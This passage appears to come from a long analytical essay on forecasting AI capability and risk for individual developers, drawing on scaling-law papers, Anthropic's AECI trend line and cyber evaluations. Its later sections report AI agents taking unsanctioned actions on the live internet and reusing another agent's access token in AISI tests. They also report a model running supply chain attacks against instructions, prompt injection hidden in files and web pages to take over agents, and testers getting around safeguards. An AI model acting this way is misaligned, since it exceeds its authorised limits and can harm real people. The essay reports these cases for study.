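Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced what the method has to learn about each family. They assume that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and instruction following, determine all the benchmark scores. Each skill grows with a model's size and training data in this way:

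skill = family efficiency + β₁ × log(size) + β₂ × log(tokens) + β₃ × log(size) × log(tokens)

The three β values are the same for every family, and only the efficiency differs. The last term allows the benefit of extra training data to grow or shrink with model size. Polo and colleagues borrowed the form of the equation from economics, where researchers use it to measure how efficiently firms turn inputs into output. With three skills and twelve benchmarks, each additional family requires three new numbers, rather than the twelve needed to give it a separate starting level for every benchmark.

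One model is enough to estimate a family's efficiency. Suppose, in a simplified case with one skill, that an average model using 10²³ operations scores 50% and that ten times the compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds. A new family's first model uses 10²³ operations and scores 60%, which is 0.41 above average in log-odds. For a larger sibling with ten times the compute, the average curve predicts 69%. Adding the family's 0.41 advantage raises the prediction to 77%.

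Polo and colleagues tested this on open models from 30 families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Yi-1.5. For each test family, they gave the method data on only the smallest model and on other families, then predicted the scores of the larger models. The benefit was large for Yi-1.5, from the Chinese developer 01.AI. Across six benchmarks, a compute-based forecast with no family term missed by an average of 11.0 percentage points. Adding a family term reduced the error to 2.3 points, and Sloth with three skills reduced it to 1.7.

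The family term did not always help. For one other family, it raised the error of the compute-based forecast from 2.6 points to 5.1, presumably because the smallest model's performance was a poor predictor of how the larger models would perform. On some benchmarks, a version of Sloth with no family term did about as well as the full version. Polo and colleagues also left the term out when they predicted scores on AgentBench, a test of multi-step tasks, because including it would have made the method overfit the limited data.

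Giving each family its own slope was even riskier. In a second experiment, the researchers provided the two smallest models of each test family so that competing methods could estimate a slope as well as a starting level. For one family, a method adapted from Ruan and colleagues missed by more than 40 points, while Sloth with three skills missed by about 5. A slope estimated from two models can easily be badly wrong, and the error grows as the forecaster extends it to much larger models in the same family.

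How much the model family matters also depends on the skill. Polo and colleagues found that size and training data had the strongest influence on general knowledge, while reasoning and instruction following were more sensitive to other differences between families. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed instruction following far more than differences in size and data did.

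### Ranges for an unreleased sibling

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) add ranges to a model much like Sloth, to show how far off each prediction might be. They treat each family's efficiency as a random draw from a bell curve that describes all families. The more evidence there is about one family, the further its estimate can move from the average.

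As a simplified example, suppose model families typically differ from the average by 0.4 in log-odds, and individual models typically differ from their own family's level by 0.3. The first model of a new family scores 0.5 above average. Some of that difference is probably specific to the model, so the best estimate for the family is 0.5 × 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Without any model from the family, the best estimate is zero, so the forecast is the same as for an average family.

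The researchers fitted four skills to the scores of 285 models from 170 families on twelve benchmarks. They predicted the scores of withheld models, such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B, using data that included smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the 95% ranges contained the actual score. The ranges were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA and for MuSR, which requires multi-step reasoning about short stories. Most of the width came from variation that the statistical model treats as irreducible, so better estimates of its parameters would not have narrowed the ranges much.

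Cai and colleagues also found that model families that are efficient at one skill are often efficient at others. A family's efficiency at logic puzzles correlated at more than 0.5 with its efficiency at both mathematics and common-sense reasoning. This suggests that a good training recipe improves several skills at once, which would make a family's overall level easier to predict from partial results.

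### Design choices in place of names

If efficiency comes from particular decisions, a forecaster might do better to look at those decisions than at the developer's name. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, recorded the architecture and training data of 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, none of which had undergone instruction tuning or other post-training. They first predicted benchmark scores from model size and the amount of training data, then added information about design choices.

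The extra information reduced the average error on every benchmark. On Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the error fell by 28%, from 9.5 points to 6.9. On the programming test HumanEval it fell from 8.1 to 6.9, and on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 4.0 to 3.5. On MathQA it fell by only 3%. Liu and colleagues chose the design features partly by how much they reduced prediction error on the same collection of models, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new models.

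Training data mattered more than architectural choices unrelated to size. Models with more than about 20–25% code in their training data did better at programming but worse at several language tasks, and a share of 15–25% seemed to balance the two. Experiments on small models trained with different data mixtures largely confirmed this. Recent models trained on synthetic data, including Microsoft's Phi family, produced unusually many question words when they wrote freely, and models that did so tended to score higher on two question-answering benchmarks. Part of Microsoft's apparent efficiency could therefore come from training data that resembles test questions.

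A forecaster could rarely use this method for a leading developer's next model, because the leaders seldom publish what is in their training data. Liu and colleagues can infer a data mixture from the text a model generates, but only once they have access to the model. Their method also divides past models into groups and predicts from the scores in each group, so it can't extend a trend to a model much larger than those already in the data. They designed it to fill gaps between known models and tested it on random thirds of their collection rather than on later releases.

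### A backtest in order of release

To imitate real forecasting, a test must use earlier data to predict later results. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) divided 38 models into four groups in order of release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

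The paper compared six ways to predict the scores of frontier models on six benchmarks. Each started from either the release date or the training compute. Some predicted the score directly, while others first predicted a measure of general ability. This measure was either the first principal component of the benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes. The table shows the typical errors in percentage points.

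| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The best method used only the release date and general ability. The researchers suggest that the date works well because it reflects both growing compute and better algorithms. In a related test on all models, not just those at the frontier, compute predicted better than the date, with a typical error of 10.2 points against 14.6. This fits the earlier sign that compute is better at identifying weak models than at ranking the best. The frontier results come from few models, so small differences between the methods mean little.

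None of the six methods includes a term for the developer, so the backtest provides a baseline that developer forecasts would have to beat but doesn't show whether they can. It also shows that scores can vary for reasons unrelated to training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple set of tools and instructions, while the best public setup known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Comparisons of developers' agents therefore have to hold the setup constant, or a difference in tools will look like a difference in efficiency.

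### From a larger sibling to the next generation

None of these five studies tests whether a frontier developer's past efficiency predicts its next generation of models. Sloth and the framework of Cai and colleagues come closest, but they predict another model size in a family already in their data. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, for example, share most of their training recipe. A new generation usually changes the recipe, which is what the family's efficiency is supposed to measure.

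Both methods also treat successive generations as separate families. Polo and colleagues estimate separate, unconnected efficiencies for Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Cai and colleagues assume that families are independent of one another. Until Meta's next generation has its first score, neither method would provide more information about it than about an unknown company's first model. The assumption of shared slopes may also fail between generations, as it seemed to for Meta's three Llama generations in the Rosetta Stone paper.

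Connecting a developer's generations would require another level in the statistical model, with each family's efficiency equal to the developer's average plus a deviation specific to that generation. Knowing the developer would help forecast a new family's efficiency before release if developer averages differed a lot and the deviations were small. If the deviations were large, a forecaster would do better to start from the industry average and wait for the family's first small model.

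Mertens and colleagues have published data that could be used for a first test. A researcher could estimate developer effects from the first two periods alone and use them to predict models in the third. She would have to extrapolate the period effect to the third period, and should do so in the same way with and without the developer effects. Comparing the two sets of errors would show whether knowing the developer improved the predictions. The test should count new generations separately from new versions of an old base model. Otherwise, the result would again reflect the easier task of predicting models built on the same base. The data cover only non-reasoning models up to March 2025, so testing today's leading developers would require a newer dataset that includes the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating answers.

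## Forecasts made for single developers

Since April 2026, Anthropic has published a trend line for the capability of its models and compared its major releases with it. Anthropic uses the line to watch for sudden acceleration and doesn't present it as a forecast. But anyone can extend the line to the next release date and check how close the new model comes, so it is one of the few public records that can be used to test a forecast for a single developer.

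### Anthropic's trend line

The line first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The line uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI. To calculate AECI scores, Anthropic applies Epoch's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores with the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores.

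To measure acceleration, Anthropic takes each model's score at its best setting and keeps only the models that beat all of Anthropic's earlier ones. It chooses one model as a breakpoint, fits one straight line before it and another after it, and compares the slopes:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it

A ratio of 2 would mean that progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic's safety policy includes a danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, so the company wants to know whether progress has doubled in speed and whether AI caused it.

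For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint and got ratios of later to earlier growth from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is wide mainly because the later line covers so little time. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Both later slopes correspond to a rise of about 11 points, but Mythos Preview came out 19 weeks after Opus 4.5 and only 9 weeks after Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the highest ratio would have been about 2.9.

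A model's distance from the earlier trend depends less on such timing. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a single line to eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point. At that rate, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend and Opus 4.7 less than one month ahead.

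A forecaster who used Mythos Preview's lead to predict Opus 4.7's score would therefore have been almost five points too high, even though the same company released both models in the same month. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi attributes the difference to Mythos Preview's greater size, while Anthropic credits advances by its human researchers. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and gave external reviewers extra details, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check that explanation.

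The reason Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend affects what a forecaster should expect next. If it was ahead only because it was larger, smaller Claude models should stay on the old trend line. If the cause was a better training method, they should eventually benefit too. If AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, the gap between Claude models and the old line should grow with each generation. Anthropic argued against this last explanation. Its technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but testing new ideas also takes computing power, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Also, earlier, weaker models had helped to build Mythos Preview, so its score couldn't reflect its own contribution to research.

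### How long the jump lasted

Anthropic's next releases make it possible to test these expectations. The table shows three forecasts a reader could have made in April. The old line excludes Mythos Preview and continues at 13.6 points a year. The shifted line has the same slope but starts 5.8 points higher, at Mythos Preview's score. The faster line also starts at Mythos Preview's score but rises by 28.8 points a year, the slope used in the 1.86 ratio.

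| Model | Release (2026) | AECI | 95% interval | Old line | Shifted line | Faster line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 155.5 | 161.3 | 163.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 157.1 | 162.9 | 167.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 158.6 | 164.4 | 170.5 |

The shifted line has a typical error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.8 for the old line and 6.0 for the faster one. Anthropic's deviation in April therefore helped predict its releases over the next five months, but extending its sudden acceleration would have produced larger errors than ignoring the jump. The steepest slope, 67.4 points a year, would have overestimated Mythos 5.1 by 24 points.

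Anthropic similarly concluded that Mythos 5 followed the old trend, "simply shifted up" by the jump. If AI had been speeding up Anthropic's research more with each generation, Mythos 5 should have moved further from the line. METR tested an early copy of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also found results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. That check was not completely independent because Anthropic had given METR some additional evidence that pointed the same way.

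The jump may have started to fade by September. Across the three models, AECI scores rose only 0.7 points in 12 weeks, while the trend line rose 3.1. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview, but the lead over the old line had fallen from 5.8 points to 3.4. Progress over the summer also looks modest on CoBench, an internal test that asks models to find the causes of real engineering problems, where Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5.

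Taken at face value, the fall from 5.8 to 3.4 points implies a persistence of about 0.5 per half-year, less than the 0.7 assumed in the earlier worked example. This estimate is hardly better than a guess, because the interval around Mythos 5.1's score is consistent with a lead over the old line of anywhere from zero to ten points. AECI scores also shift slightly with each recalculation, as public ECI scores do.

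The true uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals suggest. Anthropic produced them by repeating its calculation a hundred times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, so the repetitions share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, this produces only about half the variation that drawing a completely new set of benchmarks each time would. The AECI is more complicated than an average, but similar reasoning should apply. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

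The Opus models are a second check on whether the jump lasted. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 used a reduced set of 11 evaluations and reported scores of 155.5 for Opus 4.8, 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Opus had gained 1.4 points in six weeks, almost exactly the old pace, and was still well behind Mythos Preview. In July, though, Anthropic found that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend and that its score was indistinguishable from Mythos 5's.

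So the jump reached the Opus models about three and a half months after Mythos Preview. Greater size could explain the difference in spring, but it explains Opus 5 only if Opus also grew or if Anthropic trained it partly on a larger model's output. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, fits the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the model's ability in AI research as equal to or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1. By then, a forecaster could reasonably apply the shift to Anthropic's leading models in general, whereas in April she would have had to know which type of model was coming next.

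### The same models on the public index

The jump looks much smaller on the public ECI. In April, critics made rough conversions of Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and found little departure from the trend. Epoch later made a better comparison possible by scoring Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the generally available version of Mythos 5, with stricter safeguards).

| Model | Distance from Anthropic's old line (AECI points) | Distance from the industry frontier line (public ECI points) |
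|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | +5.8 | +0.5 |
| Opus 5 | +5.0 | −2.1 |

Both results can be right because Anthropic's line follows only its own best models, whereas the public frontier line follows the industry's record holders, which were mostly OpenAI models. Suppose a company's models have always been five points below the industry frontier, and its newest model reaches the frontier. That model is five points above the company's own trend but exactly on the industry's. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, which set only one of the industry records.

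The AECI and the public index also use different benchmarks. Anthropic includes the capability tests it regularly tracks, and it acknowledges that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Its earlier models tended to do especially well on coding and computer tasks, so if its internal tests emphasise those skills, the AECI could show a larger jump than the public index. Most benchmarks in the AECI were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which left few that could measure it precisely.

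A trend based only on one company's past can be a worse guide to that company than the industry trend. Extrapolating from Anthropic's own models before April would have put Mythos 5 and Opus 5 five or six points too low on the AECI. The industry line, which does not depend on the developer, was within about two points of both models on the public ECI. That comparison favors the industry line, because Epoch fitted it later with data that included both models.

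The AECI alone can't show whether the April jump was specific to Anthropic. Its published trend includes only Claude models, so an industry-wide improvement on the same benchmarks would look the same as one limited to Anthropic. Anthropic's dataset also includes models from other companies, and publishing their AECI scores over time would show whether competitors improved at the same time.

### Small training runs, unreleased models and plans

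Developers know things about their next models that never appear in a public trend. They can learn something even before the main training run has finished, by training much smaller models with the same methods. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used this approach to predict the final loss of GPT-4. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better. OpenAI fitted a curve to small models that had each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

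loss = a × F^b + c

F is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. As an invented example, suppose c is 1.0 and the rest of the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when compute increases a hundredfold. A further ten-thousandfold increase, which is two more hundredfold steps, would halve the rest twice more to 0.1, so the predicted loss is 1.1.

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss closely. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on most groups of programming problems in HumanEval, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Such forecasts are less complete today because much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which the loss forecast does not cover.

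Outsiders could not have made OpenAI's prediction. OpenAI published it only after GPT-4 was finished and kept the model's size and training compute secret. Even an insider with a good forecast of the company's own model would need forecasts of competitors' models to predict its rank, and competitors' small runs are also secret.

Results from unreleased models can be more useful because they apply directly to benchmarks. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. An employee in March could have known about a five-month jump that outsiders could not see in past scores. The advantage was large, but it ended when Anthropic published the results.

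Companies occasionally publish results for models that they don't plan to release, which gives outsiders some of this information. Anthropic's August risk report described an internal model called Model 2. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts it 1.5 AECI points ahead, apparently of Mythos 5, which implies a score of about 162.8. The next public Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, scored 162.0 a few weeks later. In this one case, a forecast that the next release would match Model 2 would have been off by 0.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the shifted trend line.

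That success could easily be luck, since Mythos 5.1 and Model 2 are different models. thezvi also suspects that the AECI understates Model 2, because Model 2 improved much more on a test of how well a model can replace Anthropic's researchers. He suggests that Anthropic left out some general skills because it intended the model only for internal use. A forecaster should therefore check whether an unreleased model has the same purpose as the next public one before using its score.

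Anthropic's internal models had advanced further by November. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates both models' release to 9 November. A few days earlier, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the estimate refers to an unreleased Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. He thinks the estimate contradicts Anthropic's judgement that the company has not crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

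If a 1.9-fold speed-up carried over fully to the AECI, Anthropic's trend would steepen from 13.6 points a year to about 26, adding about 12 points within a year. A full carry-over is doubtful, because faster research does not necessarily make scores rise faster by the same factor, and the flat summer results show no sign of a steeper trend so far. Competitors may also be speeding up their own research. If so, part of the extra growth would be common to the industry, and an estimate for Anthropic alone would overstate its future lead.

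Plans are the easiest kind of inside knowledge for outsiders to use. They include contracts for chips and data centres, as well as release plans. Once Anthropic had said that it would not release Models 1 and 2, they could not affect a forecast of its best public model, however capable they were. But a forecaster can't tell from plans whether a training run will succeed, and still has to convert them into a score.

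### How long leads last

A forecast of the leading model quickly goes out of date. The top position on the ECI changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If leads end at a constant rate, today's top model has about a 65% chance of still leading after one month and a 28% chance after three.

The leading company changes less often than the leading model because developers frequently replace their own models at the top. Three of the records behind Epoch's frontier line are not OpenAI's, so the lead changed companies at most six times in two years, once each time another developer took it and once each time OpenAI regained it. A company therefore stayed on top for more than three months on average. A prediction that the current leader will still be ahead next month is more likely to be right if it names the company rather than the model.

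The distance from the frontier line shows how far each developer is from the lead. The last column gives that distance in months of industry progress, at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Model | Release (2026) | Distance in ECI points | Distance in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July | −2.1 | −1.8 |
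| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | July | −2.1 | −1.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | July | −8.8 | −7.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | July | −9.2 | −7.9 |

Each score is uncertain by about three points, or two and a half months, so the table doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead. It does show both ahead of Meta and xAI. Part of Meta and xAI's shortfall comes from using record holders as the baseline. The six models are 3.5 points below the frontier line on average, and Meta and xAI are 5 to 6 points below that average.

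Knowing the developer therefore helps most for companies that are clearly behind. A forecast for Meta's next model would probably be more accurate if it started several points below the frontier, unless there was news of much more compute or a new training method. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the gaps are smaller than the measurement error and have recently changed sign from one release to the next. A forecaster would learn more from knowing which company will release a model next.

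### Markets and expert panels

Prediction markets offer some of the few forecasts that differ by company. On Polymarket, for example, people have bet on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a given month, usually according to LM Arena's leaderboard. Researchers can read the prices as probabilities and score them afterwards. Some traders may have inside knowledge, so outsiders could learn about a model before its release from a sudden change in price.

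The industry trend cancels out of a ranking, so a forecaster who knew only the trend would have to give every leading company the same chance. Favouring the current leader already uses information about developers, so such a market could have a good record by doing only that. A more demanding test is whether it does better than a forecaster who always favours the current leader.

Suppose the current leader keeps its place in seven months out of ten. A rule that always gives the leader a 70% chance of staying ahead would have an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If the market's error over many months is clearly lower, its traders know something about the companies that the current ranking does not show. Even then, the result would apply to LM Arena's user votes and perhaps not to the ECI. It would also depend partly on release dates, since a model released two days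 after the deadline can't win.

Expert panels rarely help with this question because they mostly forecast the industry's best result. Panelists typically predict the highest score that any model will reach on a benchmark by a certain date. The forecasting site Metaculus likewise asks when the first general AI system will appear, whichever developer builds it. Such forecasts can serve as the common forecast c in the earlier test, but there is usually no developer forecast d to compare with it.

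No published study appears to have compared forecasts for individual AI developers with a forecast of the industry trend on the same future releases. The reconstruction from Anthropic's trend line comes fairly close, but it covers only three releases from one company, and its baseline is Anthropic's own past. A panel could fill the gap with little extra work. On the day it asks for the best ECI score by any developer, it could also ask for the scores of the next OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI flagships, then score all the answers against the same edition of the index.

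## Forecasts of risk for single developers

A developer's risk is the chance that its systems cause a stated harm in a stated period, for example that one of its agents breaks into an outside organisation's computers before the end of 2027. An insurer or regulator would need to know this chance even with a perfect forecast of every flagship's ECI score, because the scores don't measure how much harm to expect from each company. Forecasters have to decide beforehand whether harm during a safety test counts, because several of the best-known incidents of 2026 happened in tests.

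A simple formula separates the parts of the risk:

expected harmful events = N × a × f × c

The expected number of harmful events is N × a × f × c. N is the number of occasions on which a model could cause the harm, and a is the share of those occasions on which the model, or a person using it, attempts it. f is the share of attempts that get past the developer's safeguards, and c is the share of those that succeed. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−expected events).

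Suppose a developer's models have a million such occasions a year, and one in 100,000 leads to an attempt. The safeguards let 5% of attempts through, and 40% of those succeed.

| Change | Expected events a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 18% |
| Success rate rises to 60% | 0.3 | 26% |
| Success rate rises to 100% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Safeguards let 20% of attempts through | 0.8 | 55% |
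| Only a twentieth as many occasions | 0.01 | 1% |

Capability mainly affects the success rate, so the common trend may predict c fairly well. The developer decides who can use the model, how well safeguards protect it and how widely its own staff use it. How the developer trains the model also influences how often it attempts something harmful. In the example, even a model that always succeeded would cause only 2.5 times as much harm, whereas the last two rows differ by a factor of 80. Knowing which developer made a model could therefore help more in forecasting risk than in forecasting benchmark scores.

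The parts are not entirely separate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, expects that monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) could become less reliable as models improve. If so, f would also rise with the common trend.

### Access, safeguards and internal use

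OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Such limits can fail, as when unauthorised users gained access to Mythos through a contractor, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was 6–7 months behind the closed models. Z.ai would rank well below OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber skill. But criminals may get more help from a model they can download than from a better one they can't use, so a ranking by risk could look quite different.

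The quality of safeguards also differed between companies in December 2025, and AISI could still get around the protections of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the protections were improving. Between two generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours.

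A model can also cause harm before its release. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before its staff could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during later internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A forecast that covers only the period after public release would miss this part of the risk.

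### Cyber capability by developer

Breaking into computers is the best-measured dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of the method behind the general index. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

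Anthropic's lead was probably larger in cyber skills than in general ability. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but its public version, Fable 5, was only half a month ahead of the frontier line on the general index. So a forecast for a particular danger may need its own developer offset.

However, the offset is hard to measure. Some testers had an early version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two companies were too easy to separate them. Models from the same company also differ widely. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long cyber tasks from the testing company Irregular, Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs and its Opus 4.8 only 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none.

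Counts of real software flaws are also hard to interpret. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 average, just after some of them had started using Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so part of the increase may come from people looking harder. Epoch AI says it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

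Later in the year, OpenAI's models improved abruptly. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra came out only two months after GPT-5.6 Sol and scored about four points higher on the general index.

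A model's success rate on an attack can jump from 0 to 100% without an equally abrupt improvement in ability. If an attack has 20 steps and a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, it completes the whole attack about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 82% of the time. So a forecaster can be right about the capability trend and still be badly wrong about when a particular attack becomes possible.

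The test also gives little evidence about the other parts of the risk. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error let the models start further inside the network than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges in a different set involving real software and hardware. The rise in cyber capability has not yet led to a visible rise in harm to the public. Surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

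### When developers declare a model dangerous

Developers also publish their own judgements of when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). By Astra's release in early September, OpenAI had decided that the model did reach the Critical level. Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026) also rates it High in biology and chemistry but below High in AI self-improvement.

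Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public five months earlier because of its cyber skills. This does not show that Anthropic reached the same level of danger before OpenAI, because Anthropic was deciding who could use a model, while OpenAI was applying its own definition of Critical. Their thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are not directly comparable either, because each company set its own.

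Even within one company, the result depends on details of the test. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI set its threshold at 80%, based on experts' most common answers. Astra refused many of the questions. It scored 63%, below the threshold, with refusals counted as wrong, and 90% when OpenAI counted them as correct. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for three of its tests for the Critical level in biology, partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it calls choosing the thresholds difficult.

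Researchers would need models that both companies had assessed to put two thresholds on the same scale, just as the toy example at the start needed a model scored on both benchmarks. Developers normally classify only their own models, so researchers usually don't have any that both companies assessed. A forecast of when a company will declare a threshold crossed can still be useful, because the declaration often brings new safeguards. But it is partly a forecast of the company's judgement, and it can't be used to rank companies by how dangerous their models are.

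### Safety scores that follow capability

Safety benchmarks may be less informative about a developer's conduct than they seem. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of them were closely tied to general capability and training compute. The paper reduced each model's results on many capability benchmarks to one score, then checked how strongly this score correlated with results on safety benchmarks.

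The correlation with capability was high for tests of truthfulness, alignment and resistance to a fixed set of attacks. It was fairly low for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. It was negative for sycophancy and weaponisation risk, so more capable models tended to do worse on those tests.

If a safety benchmark mostly follows general capability, a developer's score on it adds little to a good capability forecast. The encompassing test described earlier could show whether the safety score still predicts later harm once the regression includes capability. The 2024 results come from older models, and results from more recent tests are mixed.

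In one of OpenAI's tests, attackers hid instructions in files and web pages to take over an AI agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against the more capable Astra. OpenAI had changed its safety training between the two models, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether greater capability caused the drop. Astra did worse than Sol in some of AISI's tests.

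### Testing several models in the same way

Companies choose the settings for their own safety tests, so developers are easier to compare when an outsider tests their models under the same conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one such test, a cyber challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026 with agents based on seven models. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

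| | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos 5 had more runs, so the totals slightly exaggerate the difference. It took about 0.40 unsanctioned actions per run and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 0.06, a ratio of 7, compared with 8.5 for the totals. If the ten affected runs had been distributed at random among the two models' 78 runs, the chance that GPT-5.6 Sol would have had at most one of them is less than 2%.

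That calculation treats the runs as independent, which they were not. Agents left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left behind. If the nine affected Mythos 5 runs were only three independent episodes, a split at least this favourable to GPT-5.6 Sol would occur by chance 39% of the time.

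The challenge may also have been harder for some agents than for others. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

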